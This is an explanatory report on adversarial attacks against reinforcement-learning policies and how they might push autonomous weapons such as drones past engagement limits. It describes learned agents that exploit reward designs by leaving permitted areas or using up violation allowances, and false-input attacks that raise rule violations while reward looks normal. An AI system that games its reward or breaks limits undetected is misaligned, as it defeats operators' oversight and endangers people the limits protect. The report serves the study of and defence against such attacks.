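Before any retraining, KataGo needed an impractical amount of search to win even a quarter of its games against an adversary. After nine rounds of retraining, 4,096 visits were enough to beat the new adversary almost every time, and that adversary had stopped improving. Retraining therefore offers a real benefit to a defender with time to search.

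An attacker can do better than 4%, though. The adversary from the ninth round, which trained for longer, won 42% of games against the same network at 65,536 visits. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the network.

Wang and colleagues think much more retraining could plausibly make attacks on KataGo require too much computing to be practical. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes far less computing than finding it. Over their nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences. An attacker therefore gains most by moving last. If an armed force retrains a drone after every attack it observes and the enemy rarely gets to practise against the new version, the defender may stay ahead. If the enemy captures a working copy and the drone's policy then stays frozen for a year, the Go results suggest the enemy would have the advantage.

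*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for groups of robots and drones, whose makers may leave a policy unchanged for months or years between updates. The researchers attacked teams of simulated agents in two simple games, including a chase between predators and prey. The attackers saw only part of the playing field, as a real enemy would. Retraining the victims against the adversary didn't protect them adequately. Further training and switching among several policies weakened the attacks only moderately. Ma and colleagues recommend regular updates and more varied policies, which would make the victim harder to study.

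### Training against varied opponents

Nine rounds of training against rings gave KataGo many opponents but little variety. Czempin and Gleave trained each victim against a broader mix of opponents in the games Simple Push and Laser Tag. Adversaries then needed more training to beat the victim, and larger populations of opponents gave more protection. Adversaries could still beat the victims, though, and both games are far simpler than Go.

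Training against varied opponents takes a lot of computing when each one has to be trained from scratch. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes two ways to increase variety. MAESTRO chooses opponents and surroundings together, so that the policy practises against difficult combinations of the two. MADRID searches for situations in which a finished policy does badly, without training an adversary. Such methods might ease the bottleneck that Tseng and colleagues ran into. They also propose methods that aim directly at unexploitable play, one of which has worked in the board game Stratego, and defences that keep learning while an attacker probes them. None of these approaches has yet produced a Go program shown to withstand a newly trained adversary.

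### Proofs and their assumptions

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observes that nearly all proposed defences answer one known attack, which leaves the attacker free to design another. A provable defence instead aims for the policy with the best worst case:

best worst case = max over π of [min over α of V(π, α)].

Here π is the defender's policy, α is the opponent's, and V is the defender's average score. Retraining against whichever α won last doesn't generally minimise how much the best opponent can win. For example, the rock-paper-scissors player who favours rock loses an average of 0.25 points a game to an opponent who always plays paper. If the player retrains fully against paper, they will always play scissors, and an opponent who switches to rock will win a full point every game. If the player instead moves just five percentage points from rock to scissors,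 the best reply wins an average of only 0.15 points a game.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this idea. The attacker learns much faster than the defender, so the defender makes each small update against an attacker close to the worst it could face. They proved that the defender's exploitability, averaged over training, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible value, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of situations and actions.

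The proof assumes that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every action in every situation. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a drone's sensor readings vary continuously, so neither would fit in such a table. The proof also assumes that the game's starting positions give training a reasonable chance of reaching the situations that matter. Liu and colleagues tested the method on a tiny poker game and on simulated sumo robots. Adversaries did worse against robots trained this way than against robots trained by self-play. But the sumo policies were neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover, so only the experiment supports that result.

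Guo, Wu and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games* (2021) that retrained players resisted adversaries better. But in *PATROL* (2023), the same group argued that an attacker can easily get around retraining by training again, and found that repeated rounds failed to settle even in toy games. PATROL instead trains several policies for each side, always against the strongest opponent in the pool, and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side gains by changing alone. If one side's gain is the other's loss, no adversary can push a player using its equilibrium policy below its equilibrium score.

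In tests on You Shall Not Pass, the penalty shootout, a version of Pong and StarCraft II, adversaries won less often against PATROL's policies than against those from self-play. They also won less often than the opponent trained alongside each PATROL policy did, as expected near an equilibrium. The comparison was inconclusive for the four-legged sumo robots, which are hard to attack anyway.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge limits to the guarantee. It covers games in which two players move at the same time, but not turn-based games such as Go or games between teams. The proof describes what training approaches in the long run, while the experiments stopped after a fixed number of steps. The guaranteed score also depends on the game and can be low. In You Shall Not Pass, one of PATROL's two players won only 24% of its games against the other, so even if the guarantee held perfectly, that player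 could still lose about three games in four.

Both proofs also concern only the score. In the fenced yard, a guard drone that caught every intruder but crossed the fence each time would average nine points out of ten. A guarantee of at least eight points against any intruder would therefore still allow it to cross the fence on every flight.

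## Can an adversary make a policy break a rule rather than merely lose?

An adversary that wants a policy to break a rule has to aim for violations specifically. The guard drone wins while crossing the fence on every flight, so an adversary that only tried to beat it would have no reason to provoke crossings. Researchers have targeted violations in simulation and on one small wheeled robot by falsifying what the policy observes. How well this works depends partly on whether the designers taught the policy its limits through penalties or through an allowance for violations.

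### Points off for a violation

Published air-combat simulations show what rewards and penalties designers choose. Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated fighter aircraft in a project that included staff of armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office. An aircraft gained one to two points for destroying an opponent. It lost two for being destroyed, two for destroying a friendly aircraft and five for leaving the area. The researchers made the penalty for leaving large enough to outweigh the reward for destroying two opponents, the number in each training fight. In a fight with more opponents, an aircraft could destroy three at two points each, leave the area and still finish one point ahead.

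The penalty for friendly fire is small enough that training can favour risky shots. Suppose a shot has a 70% chance of destroying an opponent, which earns 1.5 points, and a 20% chance of destroying a friend, which loses 2. On average it gains 1.05 points and loses 0.40, so training favours taking it over holding fire. Selmonaj and colleagues also tried a harsher version that took two points from the friendly aircraft that was hit as well as from the shooter. Friendly fire became rarer, but more fights ended in draws. They kept the original penalty and concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. That choice is defensible in a study of tactics, but it means they decided how strict the rule would be by how the penalty affected winning. A separate commander policy, which told each aircraft whom to attack or when to flee, lost no points for friendly fire.

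Small rewards can also add up until they outweigh a large penalty. The researchers tried giving aircraft that were learning to escape a bonus of 0.1 points for each time step spent far from opponents at high speed. Over a 300-step fight the bonus could reach 30 points, while the penalty for leaving the area was five. The faster aircraft left the area more often, and the researchers dropped the bonus.

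*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes a later simulation with more realistic flight physics and different rewards and penalties. Its attack policy gained up to ten points for a kill and lost five for crashing, leaving the map or being destroyed. An aircraft that earned the full ten points for a kill and then left the map could therefore still gain five points overall. Leaving takes the aircraft out of the fight, so it can't earn any more points, but late in a fight it may have few left to earn.

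### An allowance for violations

A designer who doesn't know the right penalty can train a constrained policy instead. Training then totals reward and cost separately, and the cost might go up by one each time the drone crosses the fence. Only the average cost has to stay within the threshold.

One common method still uses a price, but adjusts it during training. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, a different team from the Liu and colleagues behind the 2023 proof, write the quantity to maximise as

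average reward − λ × (average cost − threshold).

The penalty λ rises while the policy violates the rule more often than allowed and falls when it does so less often, so the designer no longer has to guess how many points to deduct for each violation.

With either method, the trained network can still output a movement that takes the drone over the fence. Training only makes that output unlikely in the situations the drone met. Even a threshold of zero is only a target for the training algorithm, and nothing checks the network's output after training unless the designer adds a safety filter or some other wrapper.

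### Why the best policy uses up its allowance

Liu and colleagues call a task tempting if some policy that breaks the cost threshold earns more reward than every policy that respects it. They proved that in a tempting task, the best policy that respects the threshold has an average cost equal to the threshold.

Suppose the guard drone is allowed ten fence crossings per 100 flights and can fly in two styles. In the careful style it never crosses the fence and catches 70% of intruders, while in the bold style it crosses once per flight and catches 90%. Each catch earns ten points, and crossings count against the allowance but don't reduce the score.

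| Bold flights per 100 | Average points per flight | Crossings per 100 flights | Within the allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 7.1 | 5 | Yes |
| 10 | 7.2 | 10 | Yes, with none left |
| 11 | 7.22 | 11 | No |

Each bold flight adds points, so the best permitted mixture includes as many as the allowance covers. If false readings then cause one more bold flight in 100, the drone exceeds its limit. A drone that flew boldly only five times in 100 could do so five more times without exceeding the limit.

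The proof works the same way. If a policy has allowance left, a slightly better one follows it on most runs and occasionally switches to a tempting policy for a whole run. This requires a policy that can choose between the two at random at the start of a run and stick to its choice, which an ordinary network may not do. Training also seldom finds the exact best policy. Even so, the wheeled robot came close to using its full allowance. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained it to exceed a speed limit in no more than 5% of time steps, and the finished policy did so in 4.2%. Liu and colleagues' own simulated robots committed almost no violations when left alone, yet small false inputs still made them commit many, so the weakness doesn't depend on a policy having used up its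 allowance.

### An average is looser than a limit on every shot

Liu and colleagues' result concerns the average over many runs, so an allowance of ten crossings per 100 flights permits ten flights with one crossing each, or one flight with ten crossings and 99 with none. It also gives crossings late in a flight less weight than early ones. But a commander who forbids strikes outside an area forbids every such strike, however late it comes.

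Such a limit has an allowance of zero, so the theorem shows only that the best permitted policy never violates it, which is true by definition. It doesn't show how close the policy comes to the limit. The physical margin matters because a drone that waits half a metre inside the fence will cross it after a one-metre error in its estimated position, while a drone that stays ten metres inside will not. If most intruders appear near the fence, training for reward favours the half-metre margin.

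### Misleading a policy toward a higher score

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, attackers alter the policy's inputs, up to a fixed maximum distortion, without changing the robot's real position or surroundings. An enemy that only moves, as in the work on adversarial policies, can affect the inputs only by changing what the sensors accurately measure. But its movements can change the readings that describe it by much more than the small distortions allowed in those experiments. Success rates from one kind of attack therefore don't carry over to the other.

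The researchers tested simulated cars, drones and four-legged Ants on two tasks. The run task rewards a robot for moving fast down a corridor, but the robot must stay inside the corridor and under a speed limit. The circle task rewards it for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area, so the reward conflicts directly with the rule.

An attacker that tried to change the robot's actions as much as possible lowered the robot's reward but often caused few violations. A robot that performs badly may stay away from the places where it could break a rule. Two other attackers caused far more violations. One chose false inputs to raise the cost, and the other chose them to raise the reward, although raising the reward might seem helpful.

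The best constrained policy already earns as much as any permitted behaviour can, so if false inputs make it earn more, it must be breaking its constraint. In the fenced yard, a drone that averages 7.5 points instead of 7.2 must be making about 25 bold flights per 100, two and a half times its allowance.

The table shows what the reward-raising attack did to constrained policies that had no special training against it. Both figures are averages per run.

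| Robot and task | Reward, normal → attacked | Violation cost, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 → 625 | 0.2 → 184 |
| Drone, run | 346 → 359 | 0 → 79 |
| Ant, run | 703 → 714 | 1.3 → 121 |
| Car, circle | 447 → 296 | 1.3 → 89 |
| Drone, circle | 707 → 122 | 4.6 → 20 |
| Ant, circle | 187 → 232 | 4.5 → 81 |

In four of the six cases, reward rose along with the violations, so an operator watching only task performance would have seen a robot doing slightly better than usual. In the other two, the car lost a third of its reward and the drone lost more than four-fifths, which the operator would have noticed. The theoretical argument doesn't rule out these drops, because it covers only a perfect policy and attacks that raise the reward.

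An operator would have to count violations directly to catch the other four. Researchers can do this because the simulator tracks the robot's true position. A drone's flight log may contain the same false position its policy acted on, and would then show no crossing.

### How much damage can a small false input do?

Liu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the extra cost. The bound grows with the size of the false input and with the policy's sensitivity, meaning how much its choice of action changes when its input changes. If either is zero, the false input adds no cost. Doubling either one doubles the bound for a single false reading, and more than doubles it when every reading in a run is false.

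If a one-metre error in the drone's reported position can shift at most 10 percentage points of probability from some movements to others, a two-metre error can shift at most 20. The bound also depends on how likely the drone is to enter a forbidden place on its next step, which is a reason to keep a margin.

The bound is too loose to certify a weapon because it allows for the worst possible course of events after the false reading. If training discounts the future by 1% per step and each step outside the fence adds one penalty point, that single two-metre error can add up to about 40 points under the formula, while a drone that stayed outside forever would collect 100. The bound is more useful as a guide to what a designer should reduce. But sensitivity can't go to zero, because a drone whose movements didn't depend on its sensors couldn't follow an intruder.

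### Attacking an unknown controller

The attackers in Liu and colleagues' experiments had access to the victim controller's network and to its internal predictions of reward and cost. Fan and colleagues studied an attacker that had neither. For each controller, the attacker had 20 recorded runs of safe behaviour and could practise the same task in a matching environment, but it never tried out inputs on the controller beforehand. It used the recordings to build approximate models of what the controller avoids and how the controller responds.

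The experiments covered four tasks with simulated cars and drones and one driving simulation, each with three sizes of distortion. The attack caused more violations than random distortion of the same size in 12 of the 15 combinations. In seven of those, it also caused more violations than attacks that used the victim's internal predictions. In the other three combinations, all at the smaller distortions, random noise caused more violations. At the largest distortion tested, the car in the run task went from almost no violations to about 257 in 300 steps.

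In the driving simulation, the average number of steps spent speeding rose under attack from almost none to about 12, while the car's reward stayed between 247 and 256, against 256.5 normally. In the run task, the drone's reward under attack was 829 at the smallest distortion and 964 at the largest, both well below its normal 1,137, so an operator could have noticed that something was wrong. But its violations rose from about 9 to 256 over the same range, so the attack that caused the most violations also left the reward closest to normal.

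Counting violations can also mislead. As the distortions grew in the drone's circle task, the share of steps in violation rose from 9% to 26%, but the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. At the larger distortions, the drone had less time to commit violations, so the total number fell.

Recordings of another safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim, although the researchers didn't test transfer to other tasks or vehicle physics. For a weapon, keeping one model's flight data secret may therefore not be enough if data from a similar system is available. However, the recordings included the readings each policy received and the actions it took, and someone filming a drone from the ground would see its movements but not those readings.

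### The wheeled robot

Fan and colleagues also attacked a real robot, a small camera-guided car on an indoor track. They altered the compressed version of the camera image inside the robot's control system. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked drives, typically after about 93 of 300 steps. It never left the track in 20 drives without an attack or in five with random distortion of the same size. Two simpler attacks with the same limited access, designed only to change the robot's actions, made it leave the track in 10 of 25 drives.

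The robot had both kinds of limit. Leaving the track carried a ten-point penalty, while the 5% allowance covered speeding. The researchers report an average cost of 65% per attacked drive, but this figure counts every step the robot didn't drive after leaving the track, and those steps probably make up most of it. The clearest result is therefore that the attack made a physical robot break an area limit enforced with a penalty. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about the speed limit.

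The attack also assumes that someone has already broken into the robot's perception software. The researchers didn't try to fool the camera from outside, which is all an enemy could do without hacking the weapon.

### Training a policy to resist

A constrained policy can be trained against an attacker who falsifies its inputs, much as KataGo was trained against the ring trick. Liu and colleagues showed that if a policy stays within its threshold against the most damaging false inputs of a given size, it will stay within it against all others of that size. In practice, the training algorithm only approximates the most damaging inputs, so the policy may still exceed its threshold on worse inputs that the algorithm didn't find.

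The defence worked well against the attacks tested. In the car's run task, the violation cost under attack fell from 184 to less than 0.1, while the policy's normal reward fell by about a tenth. The loss of normal reward was larger in other tasks, at about 40% for the car in the circle task and about half for the drone. A drone trained against the cost-raising attack also still had a violation cost of 13 in the run task under the reward-raising attack.

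Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, tested whether such training holds up against a different attack. Their attacker makes false readings that build on one another over time, and their defence prepares a policy for this. They compared it with Liu and colleagues' defence, which trains a policy against the cost-raising attack. In all four tasks, each defence allowed fewer violations than the other against the attack it was designed for. With a ball-shaped robot in the circle task, Liu and colleagues' defence had a cost of 9 against the cost-raising attack and 25 against the new one, while Xu and colleagues' defence had costs of 16 and 4. The gaps were smaller in some other tasks, but the pattern matches the retraining results from Go.

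Xu and colleagues also report, as a strength, that their policies earned more reward under the new attack than without any attack. Liu and colleagues' argument is a reason for more caution. In the circle task, the ball-shaped robot's reward rose from 669 to 709 while its violation cost rose from zero to nearly 4, which is the combination a reward-raising attack produces.

Fan and colleagues tried their own attack on six hardened policies that Liu and colleagues had released. Three were trained with false inputs, one of them with random noise. The other three were trained with an extra penalty for reacting strongly to small changes in input. The table shows the violation cost per run under attack.

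| Type of policy | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97 | 43 | 66 |
| Trained with false inputs | 65 to 72 | 29 to 47 | 108 to 259 |
| Trained for low sensitivity | 0.8 to 56 | 10 to 15 | 0 to 29 |

Training with false inputs helped somewhat in the car's task but made matters worse in the drone's run task. Lower sensitivity helped in every task, as the bound would suggest, but it reduced normal performance. In the drone's run task, normal reward fell from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues left out one low-sensitivity policy because it hardly performed the task.

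Liu and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. Low-sensitivity training failed in most tasks, and training with false inputs did best. The difference may come from the attacks, or from the size of the distortions, which appear to have been larger in the 2026 tests than in the original training. Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained copy of each defence per task, so chance may explain part of the difference. Neither study justifies relying on one defence to protect a weapon against an untested attack.

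Owners could also add noise or bad runs to the recordings they release. This weakened the attack on the drone's circle task in 14 of 15 tests, but it also made the recordings much less useful for learning the task. In the run task, it made some attacks up to 25 times as damaging.

A plain safety margin did better than most of these defences. Fan and colleagues tested cars that a different algorithm had trained to drive more slowly, which lowered their normal reward by 7% to 15%. These cars committed no violations at the two smaller distortions and 29 to 68 at the largest, where the faster car committed 257.

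### Steering a policy toward a chosen act

An enemy may want a particular violation, such as a strike on a certain building, which is harder to cause than just any violation. Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, studied attackers that falsify a policy's observations to make it behave as they choose. The chosen behaviour need not lower the policy's reward. A delivery robot could take a detour the attacker wanted and still complete every delivery on time, so a defence that protects only its reward would not prevent the detour.

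Earlier attacks of this kind required full access to the victim's network. Yamabe and colleagues' method needs only limited access and learns from examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. According to Fan and colleagues, the method still has to interact with the victim during training, so an enemy would need a working copy of the weapon's policy or repeated access to the weapon.

In the version presented at a 2026 conference, Yamabe and colleagues also proved that a policy's sensitivity to changes in its input affects how well it resists such attacks, particularly early in a run, when a diversion can change every situation that follows. Their defence therefore trains the policy to react less strongly to small changes in input, with the most weight on early steps. They report that this improves resistance while preserving task performance, and they believe it is the first defence designed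 for this kind of attack.

A weapon may need more protection in the late steps of its flight than in the early ones. A drone that drifts off course early may have time to correct itself, but it can't take back a munition it has released. If the release decision comes at the end of the flight, a defence that concentrates on the early steps would give that decision the least protection.

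## Could enemy maneuvers alone do it?

Fan and colleagues' attack on the wheeled robot required access to the robot's software. An enemy that can only move has to find behaviour that a weapon's policy observes accurately but responds to wrongly, as the blocker on the ground did against the runner. Attackers in games found such behaviour, but they had major advantages. They had access to the victim, the victim didn't change, they could tell when they had succeeded, and failed attempts had almost no consequences for them.

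### What a real enemy would lack

The simplest way to get access to a weapon is to buy one. Ma and colleagues point out that when a manufacturer sells the same policy to many customers, an attacker who learns to beat it threatens all of them. An enemy might also recover a crashed weapon, as Ukrainian investigators have done with Russian drones. But to practice against it, the enemy would have to extract a working policy from hardware that the maker may have encrypted. It would also need an accurate simulator.

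An enemy without a copy of the policy could practise on a substitute. In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on a simple network that labelled small photos correctly 73% of the time. False inputs developed on an exact copy cut its accuracy to 8%, while those developed on a substitute with a different design and different training data cut it to 18%. Game-playing policies may be less vulnerable to this approach, since the adversary that beat KataGo won only about one game in twenty against other Go programs.

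Ma and colleagues also measured how much a defender gains by switching among several policies. When the attacker had practised against all of them, switching changed the attack's effect by less than 0.3%. When the attacker had practised against only a third of them, the attack weakened in 26 of 30 settings, by up to 43%, and grew stronger in the other four. An armed force could therefore keep a wartime version of its policy that it never exports or flies where an enemy might recover it, but it would have to repeat its testing for every new version before trusting it with a weapon.

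In a game, the attacker also finds out who won. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers that didn't know what the victims were rewarded for, but even these attackers learned at the end of each game how every victim had done. A real enemy can see a drone miss, but it will seldom be able to tell that a drone has exceeded a limit, because it doesn't know where the limit is. From the ground, a strike on a truck 200 metres outside the drone's permitted area looks the same as a permitted strike. A strike on the drone's own side would be obvious, but may be too rare to learn from.

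The number of attempts an attacker needs to learn from varies enormously. On one map of the video game StarCraft II, Peng and colleagues' attackers needed about two million practice games, and 18 million with an older way of scoring their progress. At one real engagement a minute, day and night, two million would take almost four years. Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an adversarial car in 101 simulated drives. An enemy could conceivably make 101 attempts against a real weapon, but it might lose a vehicle and crew with each failure, and the other side would get a recording of what it was trying.

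These obstacles nearly disappear in a simulator. Ma and colleagues trained their adversaries for 25 to 46 minutes on average, against victims that had trained for 18 to 32 hours. An enemy with a working copy and a faithful simulator could therefore have a fixed victim, a clear score and as many attempts as it liked. Without the copy and simulator, it would have to get all three on the battlefield.

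### Attackers with a partial view

Even with a copy to practise on, an enemy in the field sees only part of the situation. Ma and colleagues tested this in a chase game on a flat map. The attacker controlled the prey, and the victims were a team of slower predators trying to catch it. The researchers hid some of the prey's observations at random, or everything beyond a certain distance. In a second game, a forest concealed whoever was inside it.

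The attack reduced the predators' performance, a combined measure of catches and collisions, to between 52% and 59% of the baseline on average, depending on what the prey couldn't see. The baseline was the predators' performance against prey that kept a fixed speed and direction until a collision, then changed both at random. In one set of tests, the predators caught the adversarial prey in 63% of games when the prey could see everything and 64% when the prey couldn't see the predators. The prey hardly needed to watch their opponents, but they still needed to know the results of their practice games.

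Their main tactic was to flee at full speed to the edge of the map. A comparison with hand-written predators suggests that this tactic was more specific than ordinary good evasion. The table shows how often each kind of predator caught its prey when a quarter of the prey's observations were hidden.

| Predators | Simple prey | Adversarial prey |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 90% | 58% |
| Hand-written rule | 26% | 31% |

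The adversarial prey did slightly worse than the simple prey against the hand-written rule, so they had adapted to the learned policy's weaknesses. Even under attack, the learned predators caught almost twice as many prey as the hand-written ones did. Replacing the learned policy with the rule would have removed the weakness, but the predators would have caught fewer prey. The attack made the predators lose games, but they had no safety rule, so the experiment did not test whether an enemy's maneuvers could make a policy break one.

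### Bystanders

Peng and colleagues limited the attacker even further. Their adversaries were neutral, meaning they took no part in the victims' task and could affect it only by what they did nearby. In StarCraft II, the victims fought computer-controlled units while the attacker's neutral units moved around the same map. In a driving simulator, the victims shared a road with the attacker's cars. The table shows how often the victims succeeded.

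| Task | No attack | With adversarial bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed squad of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Crossing a junction | 72% | 28% |

A vehicle that the weapon isn't fighting may therefore disturb its policy, and a designer who trains the policy only against enemies could miss this. But the success rates don't show how the bystanders disturbed the policies. Some may have just got in the way, which would also disrupt a vehicle following a hand-written rule. The rates also don't distinguish a car that crashed from one that arrived late, so the driving results can't establish that the victims broke a safety rule.

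Retraining victims against the bystanders raised their success rate on one map from 0% to 80% under attack, but cut it from 95% to 35% with no attacker present. PATROL, the defence based on game theory, did better in the one-on-one fight, where victims using it won 82% of games under attack. After Peng and colleagues changed the number of adversaries and retrained them, the win rate fell to 38%.

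### Cars that left the road

Of these three studies, only Sharif and Marijan's shows movement alone making victims break safety rules. They trained two simulated cars, the victims, to cross a T-junction using camera images, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the lane. They then trained a third car against one victim and tested it against both. The third car's reward encouraged it to steer off the road and gave it nothing for hitting other cars. The table gives each victim's error rates, averaged over 50 drives.

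| Error | No third car | With the adversarial car | After retraining the victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a car | 0% and 0% | 55% and 40% | 8% and 7% |
| Steering out of lane | 9% and 28% | 91% and 97% | 4% and 17% |

The victims often hit each other. Another version of the adversary, which did earn rewards for collisions, caused fewer, with rates of 19% and 10%. Driving oddly in view of the victims' cameras did more harm than trying to ram the victims.

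The experiment has a serious gap, though. The two victims had trained without a third car at the junction, and the comparison drives didn't include one either, so an ordinary, careful driver might have caused some of the same errors just by being there. The victims were also weak drivers. They had trained on 610 practice drives, and one was already steering out of its lane 28% of the time. Retraining worked well against the same adversarial car, but Sharif and Marijan didn't test the improved victims against a newly trained adversary, a test that Go programs kept failing.

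### The sceptical case

RAND's report gives the best-developed reasons to doubt that any of this would work in war. Zhang and colleagues studied attacks that hide objects from military AI and concluded that these pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. Their main evidence comes from a field test in which a drone filmed a Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet as it drove through desert and dense foliage. The Jeep carried printed patterns designed to confuse three image-recognition networks, and the designers had full knowledge of those networks.

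When the researchers added such patterns to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patterns stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. An enemy can't choose the height or angle of the other side's camera, and at realistic surveillance distances the pattern would have to be at least as big as a football field. Zhang and colleagues add that a moving vehicle with a pattern that worked in 99% of video frames would still be detected every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to track it. That calculation favours the side using the camera because it treats each frame as an independent chance, although neighbouring frames look much alike.

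They also found that simple methods can work better than sophisticated ones. A sophisticated attack on recorded speech, designed to fool transcription rather than speaker recognition, lowered a program's accuracy at recognising speakers from 82% to 70%. Lowering the recording's sampling rate cut accuracy to 32%.

Known attacks may not work for long either. In a simulated test, metal reflectors on vehicles lowered a radar-recognition score from 57 to 32, and retraining brought it back to 56. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks and distributing new software takes hours, though discovering the attack may take much longer. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect the original researchers picked favourable examples.

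None of these tests involved maneuvers, but much of the reasoning carries over. The adversaries in games and driving simulators also got their results in software, not in the physical world. A simulated blocker risks nothing by lying down, while a pilot who flies badly in front of an armed drone may die. Wind, delays and sensor noise could spoil a movement that depends on exact timing. An enemy that wants to defeat a drone can also hide from it, jam it or shoot it down without studying its policy, and one that wants the drone to hit the wrong thing may find a decoy cheaper.

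Later work broadly agrees about the practical difficulty. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites RAND's report in warning that attacks from academic papers may fail in the real world, and adds that hacking is often more practical for an attacker with access to the system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of testing for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. However, cyber defence does not protect against an enemy that only flies in unusual ways and never accesses the software.

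The sceptical case is weaker for maneuvers in other ways too. A printed pattern fails once the camera can't resolve it, but a weapon that reacts to other vehicles must be able to follow their movements at the distance where it fights. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensor, because an attack that fools a camera is unlikely to fool a radar as well, but that doesn't help when both sensors report a maneuver correctly and the policy responds badly. They also argue that an attack works only once if the defender discovers it, but new versions of the ring trick kept beating KataGo after it was retrained.

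### The loss of the Il-20

Opposing aircraft may have caused a defender to hit its own side without any of this preparation. According to *Syrian Air Defenses Shoot Down Russian Aircraft*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a Syrian S-200 missile system shot down a Russian Il-20 surveillance plane off the coast of Latakia on 17 September 2018, killing all 15 people on board. Russia was Syria's ally, and the Syrians were responding to an air strike by Israeli F-16s. The S-200, a Soviet design from the 1960s, was controlled by human operators rather than a learned policy.

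Russia blamed the Israeli pilots. Defence Ministry spokesman Igor Konashenkov said the jets had used the Il-20 as cover and that the missile hit it because it reflected far more radar energy than an F-16, the state news agency TASS reported. Several days later he gave a more detailed timeline, reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in which one F-16 moved closer to the Il-20 some 20 minutes after Israel had warned Russia of the strike, and the Syrians took the movement for a second attack. In this timeline the operators saw and misread a maneuver, which is closer to what an adversarial policy does than drawing a missile to the wrong aircraft.

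Israel denied it. Its military said the jets "did not hide behind any aircraft" and were already in Israeli airspace when the Il-20 was hit, the Kurdish outlet Rudaw reported. The air force added that the Il-20 hadn't been in the area during the strike and that the Syrian batteries had fired indiscriminately.

TWZ's *Russia's Claim That Israeli F-16s Used Their Doomed Il-20 Spy Plane* (2018) gives reasons to doubt Russia's version. The F-16s could hardly have coordinated their movements with the Il-20's without Russian cooperation, and they had little need for cover because their weapons let them strike from a distance. Syria also had a record of firing after an attack was over. The US military said Syria launched about 40 unguided missiles in response to a Western strike that April, most of them after the strike had ended. President Vladimir Putin softened his ministry's position within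 a day, telling reporters that the loss looked like "a chain of tragic accidental circumstances", according to DW.

If Russia's account is right, the pilots made human operators kill their ally's crew just by flying near a friendly plane, and they needed no copy of anyone's policy to practise on. Israel attributes the loss to careless firing and says no maneuver was involved. The operators may have been fooled or reckless, and the case can't show that a learned policy would have done worse.

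### How far maneuver could go

An enemy with a working copy of a weapon's policy and a good simulator could probably find movements that make the weapon miss or lose. Attackers have done this in several unrelated games, even when they had a poor view of the victim or took no part in the fight. There is much less evidence that movement can push a policy past a limit. It comes mainly from tests of two poorly trained cars at one simulated junction, and nobody has published such a result for a weapon.

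The risk also depends on how the weapon enforces the limit. If a guard drone learned about its fence only through a penalty, an intruder may draw it out by flying over the fence. But if a separate clock ends the time window for engagement, no maneuver can reopen it. An enemy without a copy of the policy would probably do better to stay close to something the weapon must not hit, a tactic that can also work against human operators and hand-written rules.

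## Could decoys or false signals do it?

An enemy that can't out-fly a weapon can still try to deceive its sensors with a decoy or a false signal. Armies have long used both, mostly to make the other side waste ammunition. A missile that hits a plywood launcher in an empty field has failed at its task without harming anything its owner wanted to spare. Permission to strike missile launchers doesn't literally cover plywood ones, but commanders set that kind of limit to protect people and property, so they lose little besides the missile.

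Decoys have a long record of wasting missiles, but that isn't evidence that they have pushed weapons past their engagement limits. To do that, the enemy has to make a protected person or object look like a target, or make the weapon miscalculate its own position. A decoy can serve both purposes, since a dummy launcher beside an occupied house may draw a missile that hits the house.

Which part of the weapon the enemy deceives also matters. A conventional seeker compares what it senses with a stored image or signature. A recognition network, trained on labelled pictures, identifies objects but doesn't choose the weapon's actions. A navigation unit calculates the weapon's position. A learned policy chooses actions using whatever these parts supply. A false position misleads a hand-written rule as easily as a learned policy, so such cases aren't evidence that learning made the weapon easier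 to deceive.

### Decoys that use up interceptors

Much of the recent experience with decoys comes from Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports that since 2024 Russia has mixed its armed drones with unarmed decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both look enough like an armed Shahed on radar for defenders to treat them as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones launched.

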